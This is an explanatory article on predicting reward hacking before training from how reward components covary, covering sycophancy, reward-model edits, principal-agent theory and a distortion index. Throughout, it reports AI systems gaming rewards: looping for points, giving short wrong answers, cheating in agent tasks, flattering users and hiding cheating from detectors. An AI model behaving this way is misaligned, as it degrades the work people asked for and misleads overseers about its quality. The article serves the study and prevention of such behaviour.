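# Predicting reward hacking before training from the structure of multi-attribute rewards

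## Rewards with several parts and what a forecast of their exploitation must say

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns a rising score while doing its actual job worse. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and gradually shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for finishing the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its scores averaged 20 percent above those of human players.

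Language models go through the same kind of training after they have learned to write. Their rewards often have several parts, such as correctness, brevity and style, because no single measure covers everything a developer wants from an answer. Training can raise the total reward while lowering the quality people cared about. The question is whether anyone can tell in advance, from how the parts vary together, trade off and add up, which shortcut the model will take.

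A forecast of reward hacking would be useful because the damage is hard to repair afterwards. According to *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), closing every loophole gets harder as training tasks grow more complex, and penalizing a model when a detector flags cheating can teach it to hide the cheating.

Current models still cheat, at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests on new models, covers 25 scenarios of ordinary work and counts the runs in which an agent cheats. In early December 2026 it listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8%. The margins of error are wide. For example, the 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anything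 from 1.2% to 7.8%. In July, all five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). These figures describe finished models and can't be used to identify which part of which reward taught them to cheat.

### How a response gets its score

The model being trained is a *policy*, which is a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt. The *base policy* is the policy before the reward training in question begins.

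*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, describes the usual ways to score responses and a weakness in each. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on pairs of responses labeled with which one people preferred. It gives each response a single number, and training fits these numbers so that the gap between two scores matches the odds of a person picking one response over the other. Such a network easily learns to reward features that happened to accompany approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. An AI judge is a language model that replaces the people, and it has its own biases. A verifier is a program that runs unit tests on code or compares a final answer with the known one. Flattery doesn't affect a verifier's score, but the verifier typically doesn't check how the model reached the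 answer, so a lucky guess scores the same as a sound derivation.

When a training run uses several scores, each score is a *reward component*, and the single number developers combine them into is the *aggregate reward*. Developers often use a weighted sum. They also maximize one component subject to a limit on another, put all components on a common scale before adding them, or take the minimum so that a response has to do well on every component.

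An *attribute* is any measurable property of a response, such as its length, the number of apologies or the number of mentions of goblins, whether or not the reward scores it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, recounts how OpenAI's models learned in training to mention creatures such as goblins. Their outputs were used to train new models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

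Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on mathematics problems using a reward with two components, each worth 1 or 0. One rewards a correct final answer, and the other rewards an answer under 200 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes). Neither component is faulty, since short correct answers exist and a developer might well want them. But a bare guess is always under 200 tokens too, so a model may learn to give short wrong answers, as several of their models did. Behaviour that earns reward without the intended quality is called an *exploit*.

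### How selection and training raise the score

Suppose a policy writes these four responses to one problem, and the aggregate reward is the plain sum of the two components.

| Response | Correct | Under 200 tokens | Aggregate reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution, right, 320 tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Bare guess, wrong, 8 tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Hurried sketch, wrong, 90 tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
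| Full solution, wrong, 450 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |

The simplest way to get a higher reward without changing the model is *best-of-N*, which means drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write each of the four responses, and N is 2. The long wrong solution is then kept only if both draws produce it, which happens one time in sixteen. If ties are broken by a coin toss, the other three responses split the remaining probability evenly. The share of short responses rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the share of correct responses rises from 25% to 31.25%.

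*Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, changes the model itself. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical distance from the mean (the square root of the average squared distance). Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, then repeats with new responses from the updated policy. In the table, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the last column. The correct solution and the eight-token guess get the same advantage. Only differences within the group matter, so if all four responses had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the advantages unchanged.

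*Optimization pressure* is how far selection or training moves the policy away from its base and towards high reward. It increases with N and, generally, with the number of training steps. Developers often limit it with a penalty, training the policy to maximize the average reward minus some multiple of its KL divergence from a reference policy, typically the base policy. The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old probability. If a policy drops responses that made up half of its old probability and doubles the probability of each remaining response, its KL divergence from the old policy is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

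### Covariance, correlation and the reward gap

Whether an attribute spreads under this pressure is related to how it varies with the reward, which is usually measured by *covariance*. For each response, we multiply the attribute's distance above or below its average by the reward's distance above or below its own average. The covariance is the average of these products. In the table, being short has an average of 0.5 and the reward has an average of 0.75. The four products are −0.125, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.375, so the covariance is 0.125. The same calculation for correctness gives 0.0625.

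*Correlation* is covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Brevity correlates with the aggregate reward at 0.58 and correctness at 0.33. Brevity and correctness correlate with each other at −0.58 because the only correct response in the group is long. The *reward gap*, a simpler measure, is the mean reward of responses with an attribute minus the mean reward of those without it. Short responses average 1 and long ones 0.5, so the gap for brevity is 0.5. The gap for correctness is 0.33.

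Brevity's covariance with the reward is twice that of correctness, and under best-of-two selection brevity gained twice as many percentage points. A forecasting method can start from this relationship. But correctness also rose, so a forecast that answers would get worse because brevity had the larger covariance would have been wrong, at least for this much selection.

### When a higher score counts as hacking

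*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares a proxy, which training maximizes (here, the aggregate reward), with the *true reward*, which stands for what the designers want. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, so that J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′), where J is a policy's average reward.

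Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values all three rooms equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, there is a reversal, because the proxy ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner ranks it below. But leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom but still ignores the kitchen, no reversal exists as long as the robot follows fixed plans.

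The mathematics example works the same way. A careful policy that solves problems in full, always runs over 200 tokens and is right 80% of the time has an average aggregate reward of 0.8. A policy that gives short guesses and is right 10% of the time averages 1.1. If the designers want correctness, the aggregate reward ranks these policies in the wrong order. If they would give a short wrong answer as much credit as a long right one, the guesser is the better policy and there is no hack. The term "hack" therefore has no meaning without some statement of the true reward.

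Hackable only means that such a pair of policies exists, and Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every imperfect reward is hackable when all policies are allowed. A developer therefore learns almost nothing from a forecast that a reward is hackable. Developers fear *reward hacking* in an actual run, meaning that the aggregate reward rises while the true reward falls.

### What a forecaster can commit to, and on what evidence

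A forecaster can predict the behaviour (the policy will give short wrong answers), its severity (accuracy will drop by half, say) or its timing. Confidence in one of these predictions doesn't require confidence in the others. A forecaster may be quite sure that the policy will learn to guess, but have no idea whether this will take fifty training steps or five thousand.

Deng and colleagues measure timing by the *onset*, the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses show the exploit. They predict a spread of onsets instead of a single step because repeated runs with identical settings reach onset at different times. If a run never reaches one half, they record its final step as the onset. This is convenient for scoring, but it makes a run that never reaches the threshold look like one that reaches it late.

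Forecasters also differ in what evidence they allow themselves to use. The reward alone takes the least effort to examine. It includes the formula, the weights and, where there is a reward model, its scores on responses written for the purpose. Samples from the base policy take a little more effort. They show how often the policy already takes the shortcut and how the components vary together in its own text. A *probe run* is a short training run done only to learn how a component behaves under optimization. Li and colleagues train on each component by itself for 300 steps, measure how far the policy has moved, and then return to the base policy for the real training. Earlier training runs provide the most information. Deng and colleagues fit a simulator to complete runs, which can be on a smaller model, and add samples from the new base policy. They use no steps from the run they want to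 predict.

A method that uses probe runs or earlier runs predicts "before training" only in a loose sense. It should do better than a method that starts from a formula, so doing better is not enough reason to praise it.

A forecast is a hit only if the forecaster writes it down before the target run starts and describes the behaviour precisely enough for someone to count it. "Quality will suffer" is too vague. If the forecaster predicted short guesses and the model flatters its users instead, the forecast is a miss, even though hacking did occur. A forecast of timing also needs a baseline. Deng and colleagues compare theirs with an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe, and judge both on further runs that neither method used.

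Correct predictions that hacking will not occur also count as hits. In 2022 Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for several environments and trained on them. Skalse and colleagues report that hacking occurred in five of the nine settings. Someone who predicted hacking every time would have been right in those five without any method, so the four settings without hacking are a better test of a forecaster's skill.

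### The rival answers

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies why models that learn from human feedback tell users what they want to hear, computes the change in a behaviour from that behaviour's covariance with the reward under the base policy. On another view, exploitation comes from qualities that the reward leaves out or weighs wrongly, and its direction can be predicted from a *distortion index*, the ratio of the weight an agent effectively gives a quality to the weight the designer gives it. Li and colleagues expect the component that is easiest to earn to dominate, whatever the policy's initial tendencies. Deng and colleagues doubt that the starting point determines much, and they simulate the training, including the order of the problems and the number of responses per prompt.

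Other work examines the reward model instead of predicting how it will be exploited. Some papers test it for features that have inflated the scores of such models before, including the verbosity, deference and formatting that Wang and colleagues list. Others look for exploits that have not yet been identified. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a second model to maximize reward while evading a detector.

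## The view that covariance with the reward gives the direction of change

A forecaster who takes this view needs only samples from the base policy and the reward of each sample. The same reasoning applies in animal breeding. A farmer who always breeds from the heaviest lambs will probably get longer-legged sheep too, even without trying to, because heavy lambs tend to have long legs. Reward training likewise raises the probability of some responses that the policy already writes, so any attribute that tends to accompany a high reward should become more common.

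By 2023, researchers had found correlations like this in reward models and human preferences. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models gave longer responses higher scores. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia give a short proof that connects such preferences to the trained model's behaviour.

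### From the training objective to a covariance

The proof starts from the penalized objective. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average of r under π − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where r is the aggregate reward and π_base is the base policy. The number β stands for optimization pressure. When β is close to zero, the penalty is so heavy that the policy hardly moves, and as β grows the penalty gets lighter. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse of this β.)

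Consider the policy that multiplies the old probability of each response y by exp(βr), and then divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(βr) under the base policy. To see that no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = (1/β) · [log(π*/π_base) + log Z]. Putting this back into the objective turns it into

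(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Now take any attribute g, such as length or agreement with the user. Writing E for an average under the base policy, the new average of g is E[g · exp(βr)] / Z. Subtracting the old average, E[g], leaves

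change in g = (E[g · exp(βr)] − E[g] · E[exp(βr)]) / Z = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

because the expression in parentheses is another way to write a covariance. This is exact for any β. When β is small, exp(βr) is about 1 + βr and Z is about 1. The constant 1 doesn't covary with anything, so

change in g ≈ β · Cov(g, r)

We can check the approximation on the four responses to the mathematics problem in the previous section, where the covariance with the reward was 0.125 for brevity and 0.0625 for correctness. At β = 0.1, the approximation gives a rise of 1.25 percentage points in short responses and 0.63 in correct ones, and the exact rises are 1.22 and 0.61. At β = 1, the approximation gives 12.5 and 6.25 points, and the exact rises are 9.4 and 4.7. The approximation overestimates the rises but gets both directions right, and brevity still gains exactly twice as much as correctness. With other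 rewards, a few responses with extreme scores can make an attribute change in the opposite direction from the one its covariance predicts when the pressure is high.

The covariance has to be computed *within* each prompt and then averaged over prompts, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. Suppose hard problems get long answers that are mostly wrong, and easy problems get short answers that are mostly right. Over the whole dataset, longer answers then have lower rewards. But if the longer of two attempts at the same problem usually scores higher, training will make answers longer, while a forecaster who pooled all the responses would predict that they get shorter.

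### Attributes that a response has or lacks

For an attribute that is simply present or absent, the formula becomes easier to read. Let p be the share of base-policy responses that have the attribute, m₁ the average of exp(βr) among those responses, and m₀ the average among the rest. Then

change in p = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (reward gap)

Since β and p(1 − p) can't be negative, the sign of the reward gap determines the direction of change at low pressure. In the mathematics example, half of the responses are short and the reward gap is 0.5, so p(1 − p) times the gap is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which equals the covariance.

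For a given reward gap, the size of the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that show the habit. This factor is 0.25 for a habit that appears in half of all responses and about 0.01 for one that appears in 1% of them, so the same reward gap changes the common habit about 25 times as much. Shapira and colleagues apply this to facts. A model that reliably answers a question correctly almost never agrees with a false answer, so training has almost no such agreement to amplify.

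A behavior that spreads slowly at first can still become common. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) includes a small example of a policy that can give only two responses, one good and one bad. If the bad response has the higher score, each training step adds the same amount to the logarithm of its odds, so its probability takes as many steps to rise from 1% to 50% as from 50% to 99%. A forecaster who multiplies the initial covariance by the number of steps would get the direction right but badly underestimate how far the behavior spreads.

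Habits that are missing from the base policy's samples are a worse problem. Their estimated covariance is zero, so the method cannot predict how training will change them. Even an exploit that occurs once in a thousand responses will appear only about three times in a sample of 3,200, which is too few to estimate a reward gap reliably.

### Best-of-N and unfinished training

Training would end at the policy π* if it reached the exact maximum. Real runs generally stop short of that, but the covariance rule doesn't depend on reaching it.

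For best-of-N, let U(y) be the share of base-policy responses whose reward is no higher than that of y. For y to win, one of the N draws must be y, and each of the other N − 1 draws must score lower, which happens with probability U(y) per draw. Any of the N draws can be the winner, so, leaving ties aside, selection multiplies the probability of y by N · U(y)^(N−1). The same subtraction as before gives

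change in g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This is also exact. With N = 16, a response at the median becomes about one two-thousandth as likely, while one at the 99th percentile becomes almost 14 times as likely. Best-of-N depends only on how the responses rank, so doubling every reward would change π* but not the outcome of best-of-N.

The rule also applies to each step of gradual training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, start from an update that multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηA), where A is its advantage and η is a small step size. The average of g then changes by about η · Cov(g, r). They point out that this is the selection term of an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait. It differs from the formula for finished training only in the multiplier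 in front of the covariance.

GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, so the forecaster has to do the same before computing the covariance. This gives prompts on which all responses get nearly equal scores more weight than they would have in a plain average.

### Several components at once

Take an aggregate reward that is a weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … The covariance of anything with a sum is the sum of its covariances with the terms, so the first-order change in attribute j is

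change in j ≈ β · (w₁ · Cov(j, r₁) + w₂ · Cov(j, r₂) + …)

For all attributes together, the predicted change is β · Σ · w, where Σ is the covariance matrix (the covariance of every pair of attributes, with the variances on the diagonal) and w is the list of weights. An unrewarded attribute also has a row in the matrix, with a weight of zero. Lu and Jiang state this formula for the components of a reward. It follows directly from the theorem and is not an experimental result.

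Suppose a developer rewards correctness and brevity with weights of 0.5 each and doesn't reward completeness. In the base policy's responses, the standard deviations are 1 for correctness, 2 for brevity and 1 for completeness. Correctness and brevity correlate at −0.6, correctness and completeness at 0.5, and brevity and completeness at −0.7. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviations of its two attributes gives their covariance.

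| Attribute | Weight | Covariance with correctness | Covariance with brevity | First-order shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −0.1β |
| Brevity | 0.5 | −1.2 | 4.0 | +1.4β |
| Completeness | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45β |

Correctness falls even though half of the weight is on it. Its own reward contributes +0.5β, but the reward for brevity contributes −0.6β because this policy's short answers are usually wrong. Completeness gains a little from its correlation with correctness but loses much more through brevity. The aggregate reward still rises by 0.65β, because its covariance with itself is its variance, here 0.65. Any reward that varies rises for the same reason, so a rising training curve is no evidence against a forecast like this one.

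A developer could respond by changing the weights. In this example, correctness starts to rise once its weight exceeds about 55% of the total, but completeness keeps falling until the weight on correctness passes about 74%. At 60%, a developer who tracked only the two rewarded components would miss the fall in completeness.

The forecast depends on the units as well as the weights. If the developer first rescales brevity so that its standard deviation is 1, equal weights give shifts of +0.2β for correctness, +0.2β for brevity and −0.1β for completeness. The correlations are unchanged and both weights are still 0.5, but the forecast for correctness has reversed. The forecaster therefore needs the covariances in the units that training will use, because correlations alone don't determine which way a component will move.

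The reward formula alone isn't enough to make the forecast, because the covariance matrix describes a particular policy's outputs. If a developer uses the same reward to train a model whose short answers are usually the correct ones, correctness will rise. If the developer combines the components in some way other than a weighted sum, such as taking their minimum, the covariance with the reward no longer splits into weighted terms, but the forecaster can still compute each attribute's covariance with the combined reward.

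Lu and Jiang compared the rule with what happened to small models during training. In one set of runs, the reward combined helpfulness, conciseness and following the constraints in a prompt. The covariance of helpfulness with the combined score averaged close to zero and was negative on about 42% of prompts. With a plain weighted sum, helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while constraint following gained 0.19. This fits the rule, but they measured the covariances while the models trained, so it isn't a forecast. The sign of the covariance also didn't account for every decline. In mathematics training, accuracy peaked at 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, although its covariance was negative on almost no prompts.

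### How biased comparisons produce a reward gap

When the reward is a program that checks answers, a gap in favour of a bad attribute means that somebody wrote the check badly. With a reward model, the gap can also come from the people whose choices the model was fitted to. Shapira and colleagues work out which feature of those choices matters.

They use the standard model of preferences, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If people choose response y over y′ with probability P, the reward model should learn scores such that

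r(y) − r(y′) = log(P / (1 − P))

When a user states a false belief, some responses agree and others correct the mistake. A reward model can learn whether agreement is worth more than correction only from mixed pairs, in which one response agrees and the other corrects. The *mixed-pair bias statistic* is the average, over such pairs, of the log-odds that people pick the agreeing response. If the scores fit people's choices perfectly, this statistic equals the reward gap, as averaging both sides of the equation above over mixed pairs shows.

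Suppose people pick the agreeing response 60% of the time in every mixed pair. The log-odds are log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the reward model will on average score agreement 0.41 higher than correction. This gap is enough for training to increase agreement, at least at low pressure.

Agreeing responses can win most comparisons without having a positive gap. Suppose nine in ten of them win 60% of their comparisons, as before, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1%. Agreeing responses still win 54% of mixed comparisons overall. But the fawning response's log-odds are about −4.6, which lowers the average log-odds to −0.09, so training would now reduce agreement. A forecaster predicting the direction from preference data must therefore average the log-odds, because the win rate can give the wrong direction.

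Real preferences don't fit a single score per response perfectly. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the statistic is +0.32 and the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove a limit on how far the two can come apart. If all the probabilities, real and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's average error on mixed pairs is ε, then

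reward gap ≥ statistic − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the last term is about 0.22, so a statistic of 0.41 would still guarantee a positive gap but one of 0.15 would not.

People may reward agreement with a falsehood because they find it more supportive or because they hold the same false belief. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjectured that reward models would be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses than when a stranger does. They didn't test this conjecture.

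### Testing the rule on sycophancy

They tested whether reward gaps of this kind occur and whether the sign of the gap predicts what happens. Their prompts were factual questions to which a user adds a wrong guess or an objection. In one, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says the answer is probably yes. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks if it is sure.

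For each prompt they generated 128 responses, 64 under an instruction to support the user's position and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored the responses with public reward models. The responses that put accuracy first had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing responses did on roughly 30 to 40% of them. This share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

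Shapira and colleagues then sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model, which they had not instructed to agree or correct. As N increased, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one.

Part of this was bound to happen, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winners, and the covariance formula is an identity for best-of-N. But two of the findings were not guaranteed. The gaps carried over from one model's instructed responses to what another model wrote without such instructions, and an average gap predicted the result of a selection that depends mostly on the highest scores.

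The evidence from actual training is weaker. Shapira and colleagues compared a starting model with a version trained by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, and found that the trained version was more sycophantic. They report rates for the whole set of prompts, not separately for prompts with positive and negative gaps, so the rates can't show whether training followed the sign. Most gaps were negative, so a simple count of prompts would suggest a fall in sycophancy across the whole set. The theory allows for a rise, because a minority of prompts with large positive gaps can outweigh the rest, but so do many other explanations.

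The instructions are also a problem because a response written to support the user may be warmer and more confident than one written to correct a mistake, and reward models may score warmth and confidence highly regardless of agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the gap they attribute to agreement may be due to tone. They also had no estimate of p from these samples because they fixed the split at 64 and 64, so the test only concerns the direction of the change, not its size.

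If the reward gap is the cause, a developer can cancel it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response. Shapira and colleagues derive this penalty as (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀), which at low pressure is the reward gap itself. They prove that it keeps agreement at its original rate while keeping the trained policy as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that training without the penalty would produce. They haven't trained a model with it.

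### Forecasts written down before the runs

The best evidence that the rule holds in real training comes from the reward-model edits of Wang and colleagues. They took six copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that had already been through 600 steps of reward training. Then they retrained the reward model in eight ways, each time raising or lowering the reward it gave for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth version, the placebo, went through the same retraining with its preferences unchanged.

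Before any run began, they drew 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and scored them with the old and the new reward models. Their forecast for each feature was its covariance with the difference between the two scores. They then trained for 200 steps and compared each run with the placebo. In two of the eight versions, responses grew until many hit the length limit, and they excluded both from the main analysis under a rule fixed in advance.

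The remaining six versions and four formatting features gave 24 changes to predict. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six starting policies, and all 20 went in the predicted direction. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GRPO on three of the policies, the forecast was right for all 22 changes whose predicted sign was consistent.

Those scores are less impressive than they look, because anyone would guess that headers will increase if the reward model favors them. Wang and colleagues also tried a more obvious method. They deleted a feature from a response, measured how much the reward dropped, and based their forecast on those drops. This method got the same 20 directions right.

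No edit changed the direct reward for length, but length still changed because responses with more headers also tended to be longer. The covariance forecast explained 84% of the change in length, while the forecast based on direct rewards explained 7%. For headers, list markers and length together, the figures were 82% and 50%. The main practical argument for covariance is that it captures changes in whatever tends to occur with the rewarded feature, including things nobody thought to list.

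The percentages depend on a multiplier for each feature, which Wang and colleagues fitted to the finished runs. The fitted values were between a fifth and a quarter of what the formula for fully converged training implies. So the covariance gave the direction and relative sizes of the changes, but not how far the policy would move in 200 steps. They then kept the multipliers fixed and forecast the effect of replacing a reward model with one trained on more data, which is closer to ordinary practice. The forecast got all seven consistent directions right and explained 66% of the change.

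They forecast how a *change* in the reward would alter a run already under way. Comparing that run with the placebo removed any drift common to both. Someone predicting a whole training run from its first step doesn't have that advantage.

The attribute g can also be quality itself. If a developer can score a few thousand responses with an expensive but trustworthy method, the covariance of those scores with the reward indicates whether quality will rise or fall, and the developer doesn't have to guess the exploit. Wang and colleagues used two stronger reward models as the trusted scorers and forecast how each of six edits would change the gap between the training reward and the trusted score. The predicted and actual rankings of the edits had a rank correlation of 0.94 over steps 20 to 30, but the correlation had become negative by step 200.

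## The view that mismatched weights and unmeasured qualities give the direction

The covariance rule requires samples from the base policy. A forecaster can also compare how much the designers value each quality with how much the reward weights it. The forecaster would then expect the policy to produce too much of the qualities the reward overweights and too little of those it underweights or omits. Economists had worked out this reasoning for employees by the early 1990s.

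### Employees with several duties

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. Both could be right, because incentive pay affects what people focus on as well as how hard they work.

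Suppose a teacher who doesn't mind risk divides effort between basic skills, which the school tests, and higher-order thinking, which it can't test. The best rate of pay for basic skills is then

pay rate = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of extra effort on basic skills and on thinking. C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets as the teacher works more on the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder teaching thinking gets as the teacher does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the effort on thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If both tasks are worth 1 and the teacher gives up half a unit, the school should pay 0.5 for basic skills, half of what they are worth. But C₁₂ can be negative, because drilling the basics may make thinking easier to teach. If the teacher then adds half a unit of effort on thinking, the school should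 pay 1.5.

So the untested skill gets worse only if the two tasks compete. Anyone who predicts that every unrewarded quality will suffer is assuming that each one competes with the rewarded qualities.

Holmstrom and Milgrom then consider tasks that compete fully because the worker's cost depends only on total effort. For example, a homeowner can offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Any bonus moves all of the builder's effort to speed, so if the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract is a fixed wage. The fixed wage works because the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. By analogy, if a base policy already has some of an unmeasured quality, dropping a competing reward component may be better than adjusting its weight. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a model by the economist George Baker,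 in which imperfect measures of a worker's contribution lead the worker to misdirect effort, so the employer does better with weaker incentives.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught giving students answers to the statewide test to improve the teacher's own rating. A model with two tasks, teaching basic skills and teaching thinking, couldn't have predicted the cheating. This kind of theory can indicate which quality will suffer, but it can predict a particular exploit only if someone has already included that exploit in the model's list of tasks.

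### Rewards that leave attributes out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who write contracts, since both have to turn what they want into terms that someone can implement. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a case where the terms are incomplete. People value several attributes of the world, the reward covers only some of them, and all of them draw on limited resources. The paper proves that if optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could still increase the reward by lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

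Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. None can go below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. If the rewarded pair rises together while the other pair falls together, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5, then drops to about 14.1, when the rewarded pair reaches 7.07 and the other pair reaches zero.

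Changing the weights on revenue and engagement wouldn't protect diversity, because the theorem holds for any continuous reward that increases with each attribute it covers. The total can fall without limit only if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and pushing the world too far in any direction either is impossible or makes people worse off.

The theorem describes the end of optimization, so it can't be used to predict what happens after 200 training steps. A policy that wastes words can become both clearer and more accurate without losing any of the qualities that the reward ignores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest using these early gains by rewarding the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, and updating the choice of attributes as training changes which ones those are. They prove that small enough steps of this kind raise the true value, as long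 as the agent doesn't destroy resources for no gain.

### The distortion index

The distortion index, which dates from 2026, goes further. It is meant to predict both the direction and the severity of hacking for each quality before anyone deploys the model. The theory behind it has five assumptions:

- Quality has several dimensions.
- The evaluation covers only some of them.
- Training does make the agent respond to the evaluation.
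- The agent has a fixed budget of effort.
- Tools interact, so new combinations of tools create new dimensions of quality.

Let w be the weight that the designers give a quality and r the weight that the reward gives it. The agent acts on a mixture of the two, λr + (1 − λ)w, where λ is the share of its motivation that comes from the reward. The rest comes from values that it has already absorbed. The distortion index is this mixture divided by the true weight:

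D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

For a quality that the reward doesn't measure, r is zero and D is 1 − λ.

Suppose the designers value correctness, clarity and honesty equally, with a weight of 1 each. The reward gives correctness a weight of 1.5 and clarity 0.5, doesn't measure honesty, and supplies 80% of the agent's motivation. Suppose the amount of each quality is the square root of the effort e spent on it. The agent then maximizes the sum of wD√e over the three qualities. At the maximum, moving a little effort from one quality to another doesn't change the sum, so wD/(2√e) must be the same for all three. Effort is therefore proportional to (wD)².

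| Quality | Reward weight | D | Share of effort | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.5 | 1.4 | 83% | 33% |
| Clarity | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15% | 33% |
| Honesty | 0 | 0.2 | 2% | 33% |

In this example the index works as intended. The agent puts too much effort into the quality whose D is above 1 and too little into the other two.

### Why a value above 1 doesn't mean over-investment

An attribute with a D above 1 can still get too little effort, so the theory is wrong to treat a D above 1 as a general sign of over-investment. Suppose the reward weights are 2.25, 1.125 and 0, so that the three indexes are 2, 1.1 and 0.2. The effort shares are then about 76%, 23% and 1%. Clarity, with an index of 1.1, gets 23% of the effort, which is less than its ideal third.

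This happens because the budget is fixed. Effort shifts toward the most strongly rewarded quality, so correctness can take effort away from clarity even when the reward overweights both. With square-root production and equal true weights, a quality gets too much effort only if its D is above the root mean square of all the Ds (the square root of the average of their squares). That threshold is 0.89 in the first example and 1.32 in the second.

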